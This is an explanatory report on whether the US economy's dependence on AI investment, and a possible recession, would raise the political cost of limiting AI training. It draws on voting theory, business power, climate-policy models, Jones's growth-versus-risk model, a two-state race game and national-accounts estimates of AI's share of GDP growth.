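# How Economic Dependence and Recession Affect the Political Cost of Limiting AI

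## The argument that economic dependence makes AI hard to limit

AI restraint is any binding limit that slows the development, training or use of artificial intelligence (AI). The term covers mild measures, such as requiring companies to test a model before releasing it, and severe ones, such as banning the largest training runs. In the United States, the debate over such limits has become partly economic, because technology companies are spending heavily on data centers, chips, servers, networks, power supply and software for AI. This spending, known as the AI buildout, accounts for a good part of national growth, and expectations about what it will earn support share prices. Politicians and writers who agree on little else have concluded that the country now depends heavily on AI. Some also infer that governments will find it very hard to slow AI down, especially in a recession.

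The recession is still hypothetical. The government raised its estimate of annualized US growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because AI and software investment was stronger than it had first thought, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Even so, Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the White House, like Silicon Valley, was asking in November what would happen if the boom went bust.

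### Terms

To train a model, a company runs huge quantities of data through thousands of chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A limit can therefore stop training while permitting inference.

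Suppose a government bans better AI models but leaves existing ones in use. An office worker who uses an existing model keeps it and misses only the better model that would have come next. This is a forgone gain, a benefit that people would have received without the limit but don't yet have. A shareholder in a chip maker has a realized loss, a fall from what people already have, such as a lost job, a cheaper share or a budget cut. The share price already reflects the profits that investors expect from future models, so it falls as soon as the ban looks likely.

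The political cost of a policy is the votes, donations, allies or legislative support that a government loses by adopting or keeping it. This can differ greatly from the policy's economic cost. An expensive rule may be popular, while a rule that barely affects output may still lose a president an important donor.

The usual authority on recessions in the United States is a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee weighs depth, spread and duration together. It does not use the rule common in newspapers, two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces). Under that rule, the 2001 recession would not have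 counted as one.

The official dates are a poor guide to when politicians feel the pressure. Since 1980 the committee has announced the start of each recession between four and twelve months late, so governments react to job figures and share prices well before it declares one. The pressure can also last long after the official end. The recession that began in December 2007 ended in June 2009, but payroll employment did not pass its old peak until May 2014.

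### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion, and different evidence bears on each.

1. AI supplies a growing share of economic growth, household wealth and tax revenue. National accounts, market data and tax records can settle most of this.
2. AI restraint would cut that share. The evidence here comes mainly from economists' models of a pause, a slowdown or an investment bust.
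3. Voters and firms punish governments for the cut. Political theory and opinion surveys bear on this premise.
4. A recession makes the punishment worse. Surveys from hard times help, and so does the history of climate and financial rules after the crisis of 2008.
5. Governments therefore drop the limits, or never adopt them. The most direct test is what governments did about AI under economic pressure in 2025 and 2026.

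David Sacks, a venture capitalist who opposes limits on AI, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. In November 2025, he wrote that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." According to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts*, he cited a Wall Street Journal figure that AI investment made up nearly half of GDP in the first half of that year, which must mean half of GDP growth. His post was about investment and did not mention regulation. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote in *A tale of two AI capitalisms* that he took the post as preparation for a rescue with public money. Sacks denied this the next day. Dropping limits is only one of several things a government worried about dependence could do.

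By May 2026 Sacks had left the White House and sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Stocktwits, *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP*, 2026). This time Sacks was plainly arguing against restraint, in a post that Bove (2026) quotes in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*: "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is." Sacks added that stopping AI progress "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." The post put AI's share of first-quarter growth at 75%, a figure that counts spending without subtracting imports. Sacks concedes that voters dislike AI but bets that they will dislike slower growth more, which is the argument's third premise.

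Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI. Barnett lists fifteen ways they could lose it, most of them technical, such as the spread of AI chips to places where nobody can track them. Another is "societal dependence and public support". As AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, restraint would do more visible harm, even if the risks of continuing are larger. Barnett rates dependence as difficult to reverse, the middle of three grades that run from reversible to almost impossible to reverse. Barnett rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, but expects it and dependence to make each other worse.

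Barnett proposes limiting training while allowing inference on existing models to continue, since Barnett does not regard those models as catastrophically dangerous. Continued inference would lower both the material and the political cost of the limit. States would agree on a fixed cap on the computing power used in any one training run, which would hold whatever the state of the economy. They would gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centers, track new chips and restrict research that would let developers get around the cap. If rival states did not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm it, and they would then lose the benefits of inference too.

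The remedy protects users better than it protects investors. Barnett observes that companies are building data centers on the assumption that models will keep improving. A cap on training would contradict that assumption as soon as a government announced it, even if every existing model kept running. The remaining political cost would then depend on how much of the buildout is meant to serve today's models and how much relies on better ones being developed.

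Neither Sacks nor Barnett shows that governments actually give up limits under economic pressure. Sacks had promoted rapid AI development in office and was arguing for a policy. Barnett reasons about what dependence could do, but does not measure how large the effect would be. Their agreement is still some evidence that dependence makes AI hard to limit, because Barnett would presumably prefer restraint to be easy.

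### Where people disagree

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that the economy depends on AI. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group sharply critical of Sacks, compares the industry to an "irremovable tumor" on the American economy. Paul Krugman, an economist hostile to Trump, asked in September why the president backs such an unpopular technology. His answer, in *Why Is Trump Still Boosting AI?* (Krugman, 2026), is that it is "the only thing he has left." The serious disputes start with the second premise.

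A reader of Matthew Yglesias's newsletter made nearly the whole argument by asking whether a slowdown wouldn't burst the AI bubble, sink the economy and so force politicians to keep racing. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) objects that people subtract data-center construction from the growth rate and treat the remainder as the growth the country would have had without it. This calculation holds everything else fixed, but in a working market economy the electricians, power and capital now going into data centers would mostly go to other uses.

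The objection is good, but its strength depends on the state of the economy. The US economy has little slack, with growth at 4.3% and consumer prices up 3.8% over the year to October, so resources no longer used for AI could be in demand elsewhere. In a deep recession, many of them would sit idle for a time. The second premise is therefore weakest when the economy is strong, and it becomes stronger in the conditions that the fourth premise describes.

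Growth statistics can also make a limit look more harmful than it would be. AI's contribution to growth is the part of a period's GDP growth, in percentage points, that comes from the change in AI spending. If companies spend $400 billion on AI in one year and $500 billion in the next, the extra $100 billion counts toward growth. If they spend $500 billion again in the third year, the contribution drops to zero, even though just as many people are working on just as many sites. A limit that froze the buildout at its present size could therefore sharply reduce the growth rate while causing few layoffs, and most of the harm outside the stock market would be missed gains.

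Much of the spending on AI goes to foreign equipment, which adds to investment but not to domestic output, so economists also calculate AI's contribution after subtracting imports. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) describes the third-quarter contribution on that basis as "more modest."

### Four kinds of trouble

The pressure a recession puts on a government depends a good deal on where it started and whom the public blames for it. The fourth premise does not account for these differences.

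An AI-led downturn is a recession that starts with a fall in AI investment or AI share prices. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) describes how one might unfold. Investors lower their expectations, either because companies cannot finance their plans or because policy looks likely to change. Share prices fall, and households spend less because they feel poorer (the wealth effect). Imports fall along with investment, which limits the effect on GDP. On these assumptions growth slows but stays above zero, though a disorderly fall in the markets could do more harm. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports a similar forecast from that consultancy, provided that demand for AI services stays firm. In such a downturn, companies will press for relief from any rule that discourages investors, but limits on AI can no longer endanger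 the boom, because it is already over.

When the rest of the economy is in recession but AI investment keeps growing, a limit on AI threatens the one large source of growth left, so the pressure on a government to drop the limit is probably heaviest then. The United States had a mild version of this in early 2026. According to Bove, employers added only 156,000 jobs in 2025, and employment would have fallen without hiring in health care. In the first quarter of 2026, business investment, most of it tied in some way to AI, added 1.48 percentage points to growth, while consumer spending added 1.08. Under these conditions, Sacks compared stopping AI to halting the economy.

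If limits on AI cause a downturn, the blame is unusually direct because voters know which decision hurt them and the government can offer to reverse it. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to halt data-center construction, faced this objection on a podcast when he was asked whether he knew that stopping all AI data centers tomorrow would bring an immediate recession. He replied that the companies should have thought of that before investing so much in a technology their own leaders call dangerous, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*. Sanders accepted that AI now has a large effect on the economy and tried to shift the blame to the industry. Voters might not agree with him, and one senator's willingness to take the risk is weak evidence of what a governing majority would do.

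The questioner assumed the recession in that question. The forecasts of a slowdown without a recession do not answer it either, because they describe investors pulling back. Capital Economics is reassured by the long timelines of data-center projects, which keep crews working after enthusiasm fades, but a legal halt to construction would stop that work.

Job losses blamed on AI have the opposite effect and increase public pressure for limits. Barnett says job displacement could cancel out public support for AI development. Krugman saw little evidence of massive losses as of September 2026, but voters can act on the belief that AI took jobs even if it is wrong. These losses can happen without a recession, since a company can cut staff while its output grows. If they happen during a downturn in other industries, the government would face demands both to protect AI, as the one industry still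 growing, and to protect workers from it.

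## Theories of how economic pressure changes policy

A government choosing between protecting AI and protecting workers from it has to guess which choice will lose it more support. Political scientists and economists have several relevant theories, but they developed most of these for other subjects, mainly elections, business regulation and climate change, so applying them to AI takes some extrapolation.

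### Voters who judge by recent growth

In retrospective voting, people judge a government by how things went while it was in office, not by what it promises. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, tried to explain why the election-year economy affects the results of American presidential elections far more than growth over the whole term.

*Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* (Lenz, 2014) found that most voters say they weigh all four years of a president's term roughly equally. But when people saw graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term, they based their verdicts mainly on the last year. The paper's explanation is that news reports rarely give growth over a full term, so voters use recent growth as a stand-in without noticing. When the experimenters supplied total growth over the term, the emphasis on the final year disappeared.

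This means the timing of a limit on AI matters a great deal. Suppose an economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, and a limit takes one percentage point off growth in its first year only. If a president imposes the limit in the first year of a term, growth is back to 2% by the fourth, when voters go to the polls. If the president waits until the fourth year, growth that year is 1%. The country is equally rich on election day either way, but the early limit loses the president fewer votes.

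Such voters also punish weak growth regardless of its cause. Lenz suggests that if the 2008 financial crisis had started a year later, John McCain might well have beaten Barack Obama. A president who faces a recession shortly before an election therefore has a reason to try anything that might raise growth in time, including dropping an AI limit that had nothing to do with the recession. Richard Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve chair for expansionary policy before the 1972 election. He won in a landslide, and high inflation followed.

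The link between the economy and votes may be weaker than it was in Nixon's day. The New Republic's *Maybe It’s Not the Economy, Stupid?* describes research that found the link had loosened in recent decades, possibly because people vote by party and then fit their views on the issues to that choice. Under Joe Biden the misery index, which adds inflation to unemployment, fell from 12.6 in June 2022 to 6.7 in August 2024, but voters still trusted Donald Trump more on the economy. A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *update on effects of economy on political attitudes and behavior* (2025), argues that economic figures in the news used to give voters a baseline, which they adjusted for their own experience. If voters now rely less on those figures, a government could lose fewer votes over poor growth figures than over a visible event such as a local employer closing.

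### The power to withhold investment

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison", that companies can punish a government without waiting for an election. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) explains that a government can forbid companies to do things but cannot order them to invest, hire or cut prices, so it has to make these things worth their while. When a reform makes investment less attractive, companies invest less and unemployment rises, even if they don't lobby or coordinate. Farrelly's example is doubling the minimum wage overnight. Some voters would like this, but parties don't propose it because they expect it to destroy jobs.

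So this power would affect AI mainly by keeping people from proposing limits, which makes the theory hard to test. Bernie Sanders's call to halt data-center construction is some evidence against a strong version of the theory, but a senator outside the administration can propose a halt without having to manage the consequences.

If a downturn began outside the AI industry, even a hint that AI companies might stop building would influence policymakers. That threat loses most of its force in a downturn led by AI, because investment has already fallen. Lindblom's reasoning still favors easing regulation in that case, because the government has to persuade investors to return.

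In an open economy, companies can also take their investment to another country. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland sees Lindblom's "privileged position of business" in Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a large factory. An international cap on AI training, as Barnett proposes, would make moving pointless if every important state joined, but companies could still decide not to invest at all.

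Governments also have some leverage. In its review of Lindblom's *Politics and Markets*, The New York Review of Books stresses that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. AI companies need permits, power connections and enforceable contracts.

Lobbying is a separate kind of power, and probably a weaker one than people assume. Mark A. Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a top spender on lobbying, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. American Affairs links this result to the work of Pepper Culpepper, who argues that companies do best in "quiet politics", on matters that few voters follow. Many voters would follow a debate over banning large training runs, but few would follow how the ban defined "large", what it exempted or how much it budgeted for inspectors. Companies may therefore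 find it easier to weaken a limit than to block it.

Barnett worries that AI companies could use their own systems to change public opinion, and cites a case in which one company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. If such efforts succeeded on a large scale, the public would support the companies, so the Chamber's record would be a poor guide.

### Gains that never arrive

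Much of the cost of a cap on training would be forgone gains, such as a medicine that a better model would have helped find. Economists call the benefits given up by making a choice its opportunity cost, and people tend to overlook it. In a 2009 experiment by Frederick and colleagues, 75% of participants said they would buy a DVD for $14.99. When the option not to buy included a reminder that they could keep the money for other purchases, the share was 55%.

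Later experiments found smaller effects. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, pooled 39 experiments with 14,005 observations and found a small average effect of 0.22 standard deviations. The average was 0.16 without the original studies, which were outliers. They also found signs that null or opposite results had gone unpublished, but these disappeared once they removed the original studies.

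In *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, Persson and Tinghög (2020) asked members of the Swedish public and international experts on health priorities to act as policy makers. Participants were six to ten percentage points less likely to fund a public health program after a reminder that the money could pay for other health programs. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a law article, argues that voters also neglect the opportunity costs of government programs in general.

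If this carries over to AI, a government that stops future models but leaves existing ones running should lose less support than the economic cost would suggest. AI companies can reduce this advantage by reminding voters what they are missing. A shift of six to ten points would matter in a close vote but would not overturn a large majority.

The bias might also work in the opposite direction. Maguire and colleagues mention an argument that people exaggerate the value of an option when an outside constraint blocks it, because missing it then feels like a loss. A ban on better models seems more like a shop refusing to sell someone a DVD than like that person deciding not to buy it. The experiments with reminders do not establish how voters would react to such a ban.

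### How an expected gain becomes something to lose

Shareholders don't need to be reminded of the future profits they would lose under an AI limit, because share prices already include the profits investors expect. In the simplest formula, a share's price is next year's dividend divided by the difference between the return investors require and the dividend growth they expect. With a dividend of $5, a required return of 8% and expected growth of 3%, the price is 5 ÷ 0.05, or $100. If an AI limit cuts expected growth to 2%, the price falls to 5 ÷ 0.06, or about $83. The shareholder loses about $17 per share immediately, even though next year's dividend is unchanged.

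A company that borrows against expected revenue must repay the debt even if the revenue does not arrive. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion to build a data center and plans to rent it out for training. A cap on training then lowers the rent, but the developer still owes the same interest. If the developer defaults, its lenders, which may include pension funds and insurers, lose money that they had counted as theirs.

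Public budgets work in a similar way. A state that collects $100 billion this year might forecast $106 billion for next year, partly from taxes on gains in AI shares, and commit all of it. If a limit on AI holds revenue to $102 billion, the state has more money than before, but its legislators have to find $4 billion in cuts or new taxes. People who lose a promised program will see that as a loss rather than a forgone gain.

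The political cost of the same limit can rise from year to year even if nobody changes their opinion of AI, because share prices, loans and spending plans come to depend on more of the expected gains. A crash partly reverses this, because investors have already stopped expecting some of the gains that a limit would take away.

### Owners on both sides

Limits also protect some people's assets, and these people could come to support the limits. In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. Each group's political power depends on the value of its assets, partly because wealth pays for lobbying and partly because officials hesitate to damage important assets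 even when nobody lobbies. A rule that lowers the value of oil fields therefore weakens the people who would fight the next rule, while blocking the first rule preserves their power.

In this theory, owners of AI shares, data centers and chip plants resemble owners of oil fields. Colgan and colleagues count labor as an asset, so the owners' opponents would include workers whose skills AI could replace. The AI buildout strengthens the owners of AI assets every year, which is an argument for adopting limits early.

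Some of these owners will fight much harder than others. Colgan and colleagues use the term "existential politics" for conflicts in which someone could completely lose an asset of central importance. A chip maker can stay in business under a testing requirement, but a company that does little except train frontier models might not survive a ban on large training runs, so it would have no reason to save its money for a later fight.

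The potential winners are harder to organize. Colgan and colleagues borrow the political scientist James Q. Wilson's point that when a rule's costs fall on a few and its benefits spread over many, a campaign group or someone else usually has to organize the many. Wilson's example is clean air, and protection from an AI catastrophe looks similar.

Climate politics gives reason to doubt that owners of threatened assets will do much. Van ‘t Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) observe that banks and insurers still finance fossil fuels, that ski resorts have rarely become centers of climate activism, and that highly exposed coastal states keep voting for parties that deny climate change. Colgan and colleagues do point to investors with $22 trillion in assets who wrote to the G20 governments in 2017 in support of the Paris Agreement. Workers might mobilize more readily than ski resorts, because groups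 that already share an institution mobilize most easily and many workers have unions.

In an AI-led downturn, this theory predicts that falling share prices would weaken the owners of AI assets and so make limits easier to keep, whereas Lindblom's predicts that the government would offer relief to bring investment back. The result probably depends on whether politicians believe the investment would return if they dropped the limit.

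### What a cap costs in a boom and in a recession

Politics aside, the economic cost of a fixed cap changes with demand. Suppose companies use Q units of computing power for training, and one more unit is worth a − Q beyond its price, where a measures the strength of demand. Without a limit, companies add units until the next one is worth no more than its price, at Q = a. Now suppose the government caps Q at 60.

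With a = 100, the cap blocks 40 units. The most valuable of these is worth about 40 and the least valuable about nothing, so the loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 40² = 800. If a recession cuts a to 80, the cap blocks only 20 units and the loss is ½ × 20² = 200. A one-fifth fall in demand therefore reduces the loss by three quarters. If demand fell to 60, the cap would cause no loss.

An AI-led downturn lowers the cost of the cap because demand for AI falls. In a downturn elsewhere in the economy, demand for AI (a) stays at 100 and the cap still costs 800, but each lost dollar hurts more because people are poorer. The European carbon market is an example of a real cap that went through a recession.

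A tax of 40 per unit would also hold companies to 60 units when a = 100, but when a falls to 80 they would use only 40, and the loss would still be 800. Tradable permits keep the total fixed and let companies divide it among themselves by trading. In the example, a permit would sell for 40 in the boom and 20 in the recession. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes such a system for AI computation and proves that, under its assumptions, rational companies would use less computing than without it.

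So far the cap has stayed at 60 throughout. Whether a government should change it over the cycle is the question that Heutel (2012), in *How Should Environmental Policy Respond to Business Cycles?*, asked about carbon dioxide. The model is an economy with random changes in productivity, in which accumulated pollution lowers output. Two effects pull in opposite directions:

- The income effect: people are richer in a boom and want cleaner air, so emissions should fall.
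- The price effect: money spent on cutting emissions could earn more elsewhere in a boom, so emissions should rise.

With realistic numbers, the price effect is larger, so the best policy lets emissions rise in booms and fall in recessions, though by less than they would without any policy. A government with a quota should tighten it in a recession, and one with an emissions tax should lower the tax. Heutel suggests that lowering a tax in a recession may be politically easier than tightening a quota. In 2009, members of the US House of Representatives took the opposite approach to tightening, offering three unsuccessful amendments to suspend a proposed carbon cap if gasoline passed $5 a gallon, electricity prices rose by 10% or unemployment reached 15%.

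Adjusting climate policy to the business cycle brings a modest gain. Heutel estimates it at about $950 million a year compared with the best fixed cap, while a policy that is right in the long run but ignores the cycle gains roughly $7 billion a year. Lintunen and Vilmi, in *Optimal Emission Prices Over the Business Cycles*, also find that carbon prices should usually be only slightly lower in recessions, and they advise governments to concentrate on the long-run level.

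Carbon policy is an imperfect guide to AI policy. A year's emissions hardly change the total in the atmosphere, so their timing matters little, but a single AI training run could be dangerous. Temporarily suspending limits is therefore riskier for AI than for carbon. In Heutel's model, recessions also lower productivity across the whole economy. A downturn confined to other sectors would leave AI as valuable as before, so the price effect would mostly vanish. The income effect would favor some loosening, because poorer people spend less on protection.

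### How much a poorer country should relax

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives a way to estimate it. In the model, a society chooses how many years to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and brings a probability δ that everyone dies. It should continue until

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption. For the United States Jones takes a year of life to be worth about $250,000 and consumption per person to be about $40,000, so v is roughly 6.

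In Jones's model, how long society should run the AI depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, measured by γ. Suppose consumption grows 10% a year (g) while the AI runs, with a 1% annual risk of extinction (δ). If γ = 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ = 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If δ is 2%, it should not start in either case. Jones says the risk figures are made up to illustrate the trade-off.

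Now let a recession cut consumption by 3%. With γ = 2, the utility function is u(c) = ū − 1/c, which gives v(c) = ūc − 1. Setting today's consumption to 1 and v to 6 makes ū equal to 7. After the fall,

v(0.97) = 7 × 0.97 − 1 = 5.79.

The highest annual risk worth accepting is g/v. The fall raises it from 1.67% (10% ÷ 6) to 1.73% (10% ÷ 5.79), or to 1.78% if γ = 3. If the annual risk is 1% and γ is 2, society should use the AI for 4.8 years instead of 4.5, which is less than four months longer. Even this overstates the effect of an ordinary recession, because the calculation treats the fall as permanent.

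Under the same function, if a downturn elsewhere has already cut consumption by 3%, each lost dollar hurts about 6% more. The 800 that the cap costs would then hurt as much as losing about 850 without the downturn.

Some households lose more than the average in a recession. For a household whose consumption falls by 30%, v drops to 3.9 and the acceptable risk rises to 2.56%. Jones similarly argues that people with low consumption should be more willing to gamble on AI. Beliefs about whether AI will improve medicine affect the acceptable risk even more. In a second version of the model, AI poses a single, immediate risk of extinction. With γ = 2 and growth of 10%, the highest risk worth accepting is 4.9%, or 29% if AI also halves the death rate.

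Jones leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. An online extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of pausing. In the version corrected in August 2025, pauses are worthwhile under some assumptions.

A mild recession therefore gives a country very little reason to accept more risk from AI. If governments drop limits on AI during such a recession, the more likely causes are an approaching election, losses that influential people have already suffered, or fear of losing investment.

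### Two countries deciding whether to race

In Jones's model, a single society decides alone, but a country that stops developing AI may fall behind a rival that continues. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this as a game between two states over superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work). Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

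Each state either pauses or races. Racing improves its chance of getting there first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Losing control of the AI costs C on the same scale, and C can be far greater than 1. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

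C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/0.15 − 1.

P is its chance of winning when both states make the same choice. B is the head start from racing, equal to 0.15/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether the technology is achievable.

If the rivals are equal (P = 0.5), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6, and both states race when C is below it. A second formula gives the value of C above which a state should pause even if its rival races. Here that value is about 8.9, so both states pause when C is higher. Between the two values, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so, which makes inspection and verification valuable. If one state is well ahead, there can also be a range of C in which the leader pauses while the other races to catch up.

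Roussel and colleagues do not discuss recessions, but their scale suggests how one would matter, because it measures C relative to the gain from winning. Suppose C is 2 and a pause is possible with trust. If a downturn elsewhere in the economy makes AI's benefits look 50% larger, C falls to 1.33 and both states race. A downturn led by AI would reduce the gain from winning and so raise C. It might also make governments doubt that superintelligence is within reach. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, which makes a pause much easier to sustain.

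Governments' beliefs about C, the cost of losing control, decide the outcome, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite opinion polls, government action and warnings from researchers, but most of their examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024. Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single rational actor, though they concede that the four-year presidential cycle can lead a ruling party in the United States to make short-term choices against the country's long-term interest. The voters Healy and Lenz describe would reward such choices.

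### Predictions

The table applies each theory to a government that already has an AI limit in force when a recession begins.

| Theory | AI-led downturn | Downturn elsewhere | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective voting | Pressure to drop the limit, strongest before an election | The same, and stronger if the limit visibly slows growth | With Jones in both downturns: votes can depend on a fall in growth that barely changes the acceptable risk |
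| Business power | Relief to bring investors back | Strongest pressure to drop the limit, because AI companies are still investing | With asset revaluation and the fixed cap in an AI-led downturn |
| Opportunity cost neglect | Low political cost, because few expected gains remain in share prices | Low cost for forgone gains, high cost where prices, debts and budgets depend on them | With business power, if most of the cost is forgone gains |
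| Asset revaluation | Weaker AI owners, so the limit is easier to keep, though threatened companies fight hard | Stronger AI owners, so the limit is harder to keep | With business power in an AI-led downturn |
| Fixed cap and Heutel's model | The cap costs less, so keep or tighten it | The cap costs as much as before and hurts slightly more, so loosen it a little at most | With business power in an AI-led downturn |
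| Jones's model | Almost no change in the acceptable risk | Almost no change for the average person, more for those hit hardest | With retrospective voting in both downturns and business power in a downturn elsewhere |
| Moratorium game | A pause is easier, because the prize looks smaller and less certain | A pause is harder, unless governments also come to fear losing control more | With Jones in a downturn elsewhere: a larger prize can restart the race |

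## How much economic growth comes from AI investment

Most of these theories predict that a government will face more pressure when a limit on AI would take away more growth, so AI's share of growth matters. Published estimates of that share for 2025 and 2026 range from almost nothing to more than 75%. Economists broadly agree on how much companies spent, but they differ over which spending to count as AI, whether to subtract imports and which months to look at.

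### Finding AI in the national accounts

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, sorts investment by what companies buy, such as buildings, software or trucks. It has no separate category for AI. A server that trains a chatbot and a desktop computer in a dentist's office both count as "computers and peripheral equipment".

Company reports are not a much better measure of AI investment. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), points out that Amazon spends more on property and equipment than any other technology company, but that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of what it owned at the end of 2025. Much of its spending goes to warehouses and deliveries. Technology companies also lease data centers, which their investment figures leave out.

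Economists choose categories that contain a lot of AI spending and make an assumption about how much of each is AI. They can treat all growth in a category as AI, or extend the old trend and attribute only the spending above it to AI. Epoch AI, a research group, takes the second approach for computers, using the trend from 2015 to 2022. It then adds data-center construction and its own estimate of networking equipment, because the official category mixes data-center switches with telecom gear. It estimates the world market for one main type of switch at about $36 billion a year in late 2025 and assigns 70%, or about $25 billion, to the United States.

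Epoch's method excludes most ordinary office computers. But Soto and colleagues warn that the kind of trend it relies on becomes less reliable with time, since nobody knows what companies would be spending on computers now if AI had not taken off. Epoch also measures AI spending relative to GDP, not how much that spending contributes to growth.

### The Federal Reserve calculation

Soto and colleagues add up four categories: software, data-center buildings, power facilities, and computers with their peripheral equipment. They count each category whole. Its contribution to growth is roughly

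share of GDP in the previous quarter × growth during the quarter × 4.

If computers are 1% of GDP and spending on them grows 5% in a quarter after inflation, that spending contributes about 1% × 5% × 4, or 0.2 percentage points, to annualized GDP growth. Multiplying by 4 converts the quarterly rate into an annual one. The full formula also includes a small term for compounding.

The next step is to subtract imports. When a company in Virginia buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, US investment rises by $1 million. Statisticians then subtract $1 million of imports, because the server was made abroad. The two entries cancel out, so the purchase itself neither raises nor lowers US GDP. An estimate that counts the investment but not the import wrongly includes Taiwanese output in US GDP.

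BEA's figures for imports of computers, peripherals and parts include some laptops for households. Soto and colleagues assume that computers are split between companies and households in the same proportion as other goods. They would subtract 60% of computer imports, for example, if capital goods made up 60% of all imports of capital and consumer goods. They apply the same method to exports.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports that in the last quarter of 2025, the four categories added 0.75 percentage points to growth and net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, AI added 0.73 points after a subtraction of 0.45 for imports, so it added 1.18 before imports.

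The economy grew at an annual rate of 0.5% in the first of these quarters and 2.1% in the second, according to the estimates available at the time. AI supplied 28% and then 35% of that growth after imports are subtracted, and 150% and then 56% before. The share could reach 150% because everything else in the sum, including imports, came to less than zero. When growth is close to zero, even a small contribution is a large share of it, so percentage points are a better guide to how much a limit could reduce growth.

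These figures are still rough. Spending on software and power facilities includes a lot that is unrelated to AI, which pushes the estimate up. Leaving out communication equipment pushes it down, because some of that equipment goes into data centers.

Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* describes the same Federal Reserve work but puts AI's contribution to first-quarter growth at 0.63 points out of 1.6%. The figures probably differ because BEA revised its data. In June, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised first-quarter growth from 1.6% to 2.1%, mainly because imports, including imports of capital goods, were lower than first estimated. With fewer imports to subtract, AI's contribution also rose, from 0.63 to 0.73 points, but its share of growth fell from 39% to 35% because total growth rose proportionally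 more. In September, BEA raised first-quarter growth again, to 2.5%. If AI's contribution stayed at 0.73 points, its share is now 29%.

David Sacks put AI's share of growth that quarter at 75%. With growth of 2.1%, AI would have had to contribute almost 1.6 points. The Federal Reserve method gives 1.18 points before subtracting imports and 0.73 after. Sacks's share is therefore too high by about a third if imports are ignored and by more than 100% if they are subtracted. He may have counted all business investment, including non-AI items such as delivery trucks and factory buildings. That investment added 1.48 points, which is 74% of the 2.0% growth in BEA's first estimate for the quarter.

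### How other estimates compare

Estimates of how much AI contributes to US economic growth depend heavily on what they count. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), by James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, compares several measures using the same data. The broadest includes software, data centers and all information processing equipment, even photocopiers and medical instruments, and accounts for 50% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. A stricter measure without the photocopiers gives 44%, and subtracting net imports of computers and chips lowers it to 36%. Knightley suspects that even this is slightly high and settles on about a third.

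Knightley compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so one unusual month of imports affects the result less than it does in the Federal Reserve series. The two methods give similar results for 2026, which is somewhat reassuring, although they use much of the same data and would share any error in it.

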